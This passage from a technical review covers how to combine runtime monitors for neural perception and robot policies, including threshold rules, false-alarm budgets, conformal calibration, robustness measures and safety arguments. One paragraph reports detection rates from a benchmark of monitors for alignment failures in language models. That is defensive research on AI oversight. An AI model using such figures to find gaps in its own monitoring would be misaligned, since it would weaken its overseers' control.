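In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) compared the two rules on networks that turn camera images into robot movements. Their system, FIPER, combines a novelty detector with a measure of uncertainty about the next movements. The novelty detector uses a network trained to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar observations, so a large copying error suggests novelty. The uncertainty measure is the entropy of several sampled movements.

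The table shows the averages over five tasks, such as stacking blocks and pushing a chair. Römer and colleagues tried three ways of setting thresholds, one of which was constant and two of which varied over the course of a run:

| Rule | Threshold | Failed runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire | constant | 59% | 13% |
| Both fire | band around the average score | 72% | 16% |
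| Both fire | separate limit for each moment | 91% | 35% |
| Either fires | constant | 93% | 57% |
| Either fires | band around the average score | 98% | 82% |
| Either fires | separate limit for each moment | 100% | 95% |

With the same type of threshold, the "either" rule always catches more failures and raises more false alarms, so the third and fourth rows give a fairer comparison. In those rows, the two rules catch nearly the same share of failures, but the "both" rule flags 35% of successful runs, compared with 57% for the "either" rule. It also warns later, after 30% of the maximum run length instead of 20%.

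Combining the monitors in FIPER gave an average balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes accepted) of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the uncertainty measure alone. Most of that gain came from the chair task, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.96. On three of the other tasks, it rose by 0.01 or less.

The "either" rule worked better in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), where one part of the system estimates the risk of failure from the current image and the other predicts the risk after the robot's next planned movements. Together they reached a balanced accuracy of 0.770 on one set of tasks, compared with 0.744 and 0.764 separately, and they also warned earlier. ReAP learned from failed runs, whereas FIPER used only successful ones. FIPER's scores can also rise for harmless reasons, such as a new scene that the robot can handle,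 which is probably why requiring agreement helps.

### Dividing the false alarm budget

Under the "any" rule, the combined false alarm rate is at most the sum of the monitors' separate rates. An engineer who can accept a combined rate of 5% can therefore set one monitor's rate to 3% and another's to 2% without knowing how their alarms overlap.

The best way to divide the allowed false alarms between the monitors depends on how many more errors each monitor catches per additional false alarm. The following invented example has 60 near-boundary errors and 40 errors on novel inputs. For simplicity, each monitor catches only the kind of error it is designed for.

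| Budget for robustness check / novelty monitor | Near-boundary errors caught | Novel errors caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 0% | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| 4% / 1% | 43 | 16 | 59 |
| 3% / 2% | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| 2% / 3% | 33 | 25 | 58 |
| 1% / 4% | 24 | 27 | 51 |
| 0% / 5% | 0 | 28 | 28 |

Each monitor catches fewer additional errors with every percentage point added to its share of the budget, so splitting the budget works better than giving it all to one monitor. The best split is 3% for the robustness check and 2% for the novelty monitor.

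The best split depends on the mix of errors. If 90 of the 100 errors were near the boundary and each monitor caught the same proportions as before, the robustness check alone would catch 69 errors and the 3%/2% split would catch 64. But if missing a novel object were five times as harmful as missing a near-boundary error, the 3%/2% split would again be the best of the six. The engineer therefore has to estimate how often each failure occurs and how much harm it does before setting any threshold.

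If the monitors' false alarms overlap, the combined rate will be below 5%, so the thresholds can be looser. The engineer can measure the combined rate on familiar validation images, adjust the thresholds and confirm the new rate on images not used for the adjustment.

Setting thresholds per drive instead of per frame also deals with false alarms that occur in clusters. Römer and colleagues use conformal prediction, a method that turns past scores into a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. In the simplest version, the engineer records the highest score in each of M successful drives and uses the largest as the threshold. If a new drive comes from the same conditions, the chance that its score ever exceeds the threshold is at most 1/(M + 1). A guarantee of false alarms on at most 1% of drives therefore requires at least 99 calibration drives. Two monitors, each calibrated to 1%, raise false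 alarms on at most 2% of drives under the "any" rule and at most 1% under the "all" rule.

The guarantee does not extend to unfamiliar conditions. Römer and colleagues set their thresholds for false alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but with the constant threshold FIPER flagged 13% of successful runs, even when an alarm required both scores to exceed their thresholds. Some of those runs took place in changed scenes. Römer and colleagues also trained the novelty detector on the calibration runs, which weakens the guarantee.

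### Comparing combinations at equal false alarm rates

Combining monitors is worthwhile only if together they catch more errors than any one of them would alone at the same false alarm rate. In the earlier example, monitors A and B together miss 10% of errors and raise false alarms on 7.85% of correct predictions. Suppose A's threshold were loosened until A alone had the same false alarm rate. If its miss rate then fell from 25% to 9%, using A alone would be better.

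AUROC averages over all thresholds, so the detector with the best AUROC may not be the best at a particular threshold. For one of the nine kinds of anomaly in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, the detector with the best AUROC did not have the fewest false alarms at 95% detection.

A test on language models shows what the comparison should look like. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combined a guard model, which looks for bad behaviour, with two novelty detectors. One uses Mahalanobis distance and the other uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is. The table shows the share of bad behaviour each combination caught at a fixed total false alarm rate:

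| Monitor | 0.5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 33.7% | 38.8% | 44.1% |
| Ensemble of guard models | 34.0% | 37.0% | 42.5% |
| Guard and perplexity | 36.0% | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 34.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
| All three | 35.5% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

Adding a different kind of monitor improved detection at every false alarm rate, while adding more guard models barely improved it or made it slightly worse. But at a 2% false alarm rate, adding perplexity as a third kind of monitor, alongside the guard model and Mahalanobis distance, reduced detection from 56.3% to 50.2%. These figures are not evidence about camera images, but a perception benchmark could use the same design.

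### Robustness and uncertainty in one ranking

Detavernier and De Bock have tested whether uncertainty works better together with robustness in their sense, which concerns changes to the model, not to the input. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, mix the learned distribution P with any other distribution Q, which gives (1 − ε)P + εQ, and look for the smallest ε at which some Q can change the prediction. The result is

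r = Δ / (1 + Δ), with Δ = P(c₁, f) − P(c₂, f)

Here P(c, f) is the probability that class c and the features f occur together, and c₁ and c₂ are the two most probable classes.

Suppose two classes have joint probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002 with the observed features. The classifier's confidence is 0.006/0.008 = 0.75, and r is about 0.004. If the features were a hundred times rarer, the joint probabilities might be 0.00006 and 0.00002. Confidence would still be 0.75, but r would fall to 0.00004. Because r depends on rarity as well as ambiguity, it is partly a novelty score. Detavernier and De Bock call this measure global. Their local measure is instead based on changes to the model's individual parameters that keep its structure the same.

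Each measure is evaluated by rejecting predictions one at a time, starting with those the measure ranks least reliable, and plotting the accuracy of the rest. The area under this accuracy-rejection curve is the average accuracy over all rejection rates, so it equals one minus the AURC.

The 2026 study by Detavernier and De Bock compares two robustness measures with six uncertainty measures on 14 datasets. It tests them on naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each class, and generative forests, which are related to decision trees. The local robustness measure had the largest area on six datasets with naive Bayes and on seven with the forests. When they trained naive Bayes on 50 examples and corrupted a fifth of the feature values, the local measure had the largest area on nine datasets.

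To combine two measures, they rank the predictions by each and take a weighted average of the positions:

h = γ × (position by uncertainty) + (1 − γ) × (position by robustness)

If γ = 0.5, a prediction ranked 10th by uncertainty and 50th by robustness gets a combined position of 30. The software sets γ separately for each dataset, using the training data. A vehicle receives images one at a time, so it would have to use percentiles among stored validation images instead of these positions.

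Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, first tried this with naive Bayes. On data about breast cancer, the area was 0.9968 for entropy, 0.9961 for global robustness and 0.9978 for the combination, with γ = 0.53. The 2026 study reports that the combination wins in most cases, but this count includes ties. The following counts separate them:

| Classifier | Robustness measure added | Better than both | Equal to the better one | Worse than the better one |
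|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | local | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Naive Bayes | global | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Generative forests | local | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Generative forests | global | 1 | 9 | 4 |

In all 26 ties, the chosen γ was 0 or 1, so the software used only one of the two measures. Only naive Bayes with the global measure often benefited from mixing them.

These results apply to perception only by analogy. The datasets are tables, such as medical or bank records, with at most 29 discrete features, and the studies change the model's distribution instead of the input. The results make it plausible that robustness and uncertainty provide different information, but they do not show that checking the robustness radius would improve on an ensemble for camera images.

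### The extension to neural networks

Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, removed the need for joint probabilities. Their measure works with any classifier that outputs class probabilities, including a neural network:

r = (p₁ − p₂) / p₁

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities. For the softmax values 0.84 and 0.11, r is about 0.87.

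In a softmax network, p₂/p₁ equals exp(−(z₁ − z₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities and z₁ and z₂ are their raw scores, so the new measure ranks inputs by the gap between those scores. A Lipschitz certificate divides the same gap by a constant, which gives the same ranking for a given network, but only the certificate bounds the effect of a change to the input. Unlike the global measure, the new measure does not respond to rarity. It would probably add little to a monitor that already uses the class scores.

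Lassance and De Bock warn that their robustness measure may favour overconfident predictions, and recommend calibrating the classifier first. On 15 tabular datasets, accuracy rose as they rejected the least robust predictions. They also used the measure to switch between two classifiers, choosing the second only when its prediction was more robust than the first's by a large enough margin. One version of this method was more accurate than the best single classifier on 11 of the 15 datasets, and on 12 after they corrupted 5% of the labels. A vehicle with two networks could use a similar rule to choose between their answers instead of rejecting both.

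### Learned combinations

One way to combine monitors is to train another model to estimate from their scores whether the perception network's prediction is wrong. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) calls this meta-classification and notes that such a model can also use the network's inputs, outputs or saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a prediction.

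*Insufficiency-Driven DNN Error Detection in the Context of SOTIF* (Hacker and Seewig, 2023) presents a learned combination of monitors for traffic signs. SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, concerns hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate for the situation. According to Schotschneider and colleagues, Hacker and Seewig's system has separate monitors for robustness, using adversarial changes, for interpretability, using saliency maps, and for uncertainty, using confidence scores. A meta-model combines their outputs to predict the conditions that trigger errors.

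The sign detector was YOLOv2 and the classifier was a five-layer convolutional network. The tests used German traffic-sign datasets and computer-generated driving scenes, and covered novel inputs, attacks and errors on familiar signs. Hacker and Seewig report that the network performed better with the monitors than without them, and better than with existing monitoring methods. These tests are closer to a vehicle's task than the tabular experiments, but results from a small classifier are weak evidence of how a large modern detector would behave.

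The main risk is that the meta-model learns only the failures in its training set. If those failures are all attacks that leave the image close to the perception network's training data, the novelty score does not help predict them, so the meta-model may give it a weight near zero. An animal on the road could then produce an extreme novelty score without raising an alarm. The "any" rule avoids this problem because an alarm from one monitor is enough.

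Even a single learned weight can be far from the best value. In one of Detavernier and De Bock's tests, the software set γ to 1, which ignores robustness, although the best value on the test data was 0.01. The resulting area under the curve was 0.931, compared with 0.944 for robustness alone.

To test for this, an engineer can leave one kind of failure out of training and measure the miss rate on it, then repeat this for each kind. Randomly splitting the images is not enough, because every kind of failure would then appear in both the training and test sets. As a further safeguard, the engineer can keep a separate limit on each monitor's score, so that an extreme value raises an alarm whatever the meta-model's output. Any false alarms these limits add must fit within the same false alarm budget.

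### Running order under a latency limit

The combination rule affects how much computation the monitors need. Suppose one monitor takes 1 ms and flags 5% of frames, and a second takes 17 ms, as Yan and Weng's RR-BS radius estimate did. Under the "all" rule, the second monitor has to run only on frames the first one flags, so the average time is 1 + 0.05 × 17 = 1.85 ms. Under the "any" rule, it has to run on every frame the first one accepts, so the average is 17.15 ms. A vehicle has to reserve time for the worst case, which is 18 ms under both rules.

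Running a slow check only on inputs that a fast monitor flags saves time, but it turns the "any" rule into something close to the "all" rule, since inputs the fast monitor accepts never reach the slow check. Confidence is a poor choice for the fast monitor because an attacked image can have higher confidence than the original and would then skip the robustness check.

Running monitors in parallel avoids this problem if the computer has enough capacity. Confidence scores and density-based detectors can use values from the network's forward pass, while robustness checks, ensembles and dropout need more passes.

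Slow monitors can also run less often. Fog and darkness usually change gradually, so a monitor for the whole scene might run once a second. But a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time, so checks of individual signs and obstacles need to run more often, or at least whenever a new object appears.

### Matching responses to alarms

Using a single combined alarm discards information about what went wrong. Different alarms often call for different responses:

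| Alarm | Would waiting for another frame help? | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness check on one sign | often, because the view changes as the car approaches | ignore the reading and try again |
| Novelty monitor on one object | rarely, because the object is still unfamiliar | treat it as an unknown obstacle |
| Novelty monitor on the whole scene | not until conditions change | slow down and rely more on other sensors |
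| Operating-conditions monitor | not until conditions change | hand over control or stop safely |

A system can tolerate more false alarms when the response is mild, so the engineer can set a separate limit on false alarms for each response. In the earlier example, the vehicle could discard a reading when either monitor fires and slow down only when both do. If the monitors' false alarms were independent, each hour the vehicle would discard about 2,830 correct readings but slow down unnecessarily on only about 54 frames.

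This arrangement is unsuitable for failures that only one monitor can catch. If only the novelty monitor reacts to an animal, the vehicle will discard the label but not slow down. For such failures, that monitor's alarm alone should trigger a strong response. Römer and colleagues likewise suggest the "either" rule when a failure could endanger people or damage expensive equipment.

### Monitors as evidence in a safety argument

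A safety argument sets out why a system is acceptably safe and gives the evidence for each claim. When a monitor raises no alarm, this supports a different claim for each kind of monitor:

| Monitor without an alarm | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Certified robustness check | no change up to the certified size alters this prediction | the prediction is correct |
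| Estimated robustness radius | the search found no small change that alters the prediction | no such change exists |
| Activation-pattern monitor or density-based detector | the measured values resemble those from training | the input is familiar in every relevant way |
| Ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout | the predictions mostly agree | the shared answer is correct |
| Learned combination | errors of the tested kinds pass at a measured rate | errors of other kinds pass at the same rate |

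Certificates from randomized smoothing support the first claim only with high probability, and every certificate depends on correct software. None of these claims is enough to show that a prediction is right. The argument must also include the network's error rate and the monitors' combined miss rate under the vehicle's operating conditions.

The number of errors that get past two monitors depends on how much their misses overlap. Suppose the network gets 2% of frames wrong, or 720 an hour at ten frames a second. If the monitors have miss rates of 25% and 40% and their misses are independent, 72 errors an hour pass without an alarm. If the second monitor also misses every error that the first one misses, 180 do. Anyone who relies on the lower figure has to measure the overlap and show that the monitors miss different errors.

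Römer and colleagues prove a limit on how often FIPER raises false alarms on successful runs, but point out that a similar limit on missed failures would require examples of failures. Their guarantee therefore supports claims about the system's availability but not about its safety.

According to *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), two safety standards for road vehicles suggest runtime monitoring to detect software errors: SOTIF and ISO 26262, which covers electrical and electronic faults. Traditional monitors use fixed rules to detect events such as a software crash or a departure from the permitted operating conditions. Predicting when a neural network will be wrong is a different task, so experience with traditional monitors is little evidence that a novelty detector works.

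The newer specification ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI safety in road vehicles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues that complying with it means reassessing AI components that engineers had not classified as safety-relevant, because perception errors can still lead to dangerous behaviour. By the same reasoning, if the safety argument relies on a learned monitor's alarms, the monitor's misses and software faults need the same analysis as those of the network it checks.
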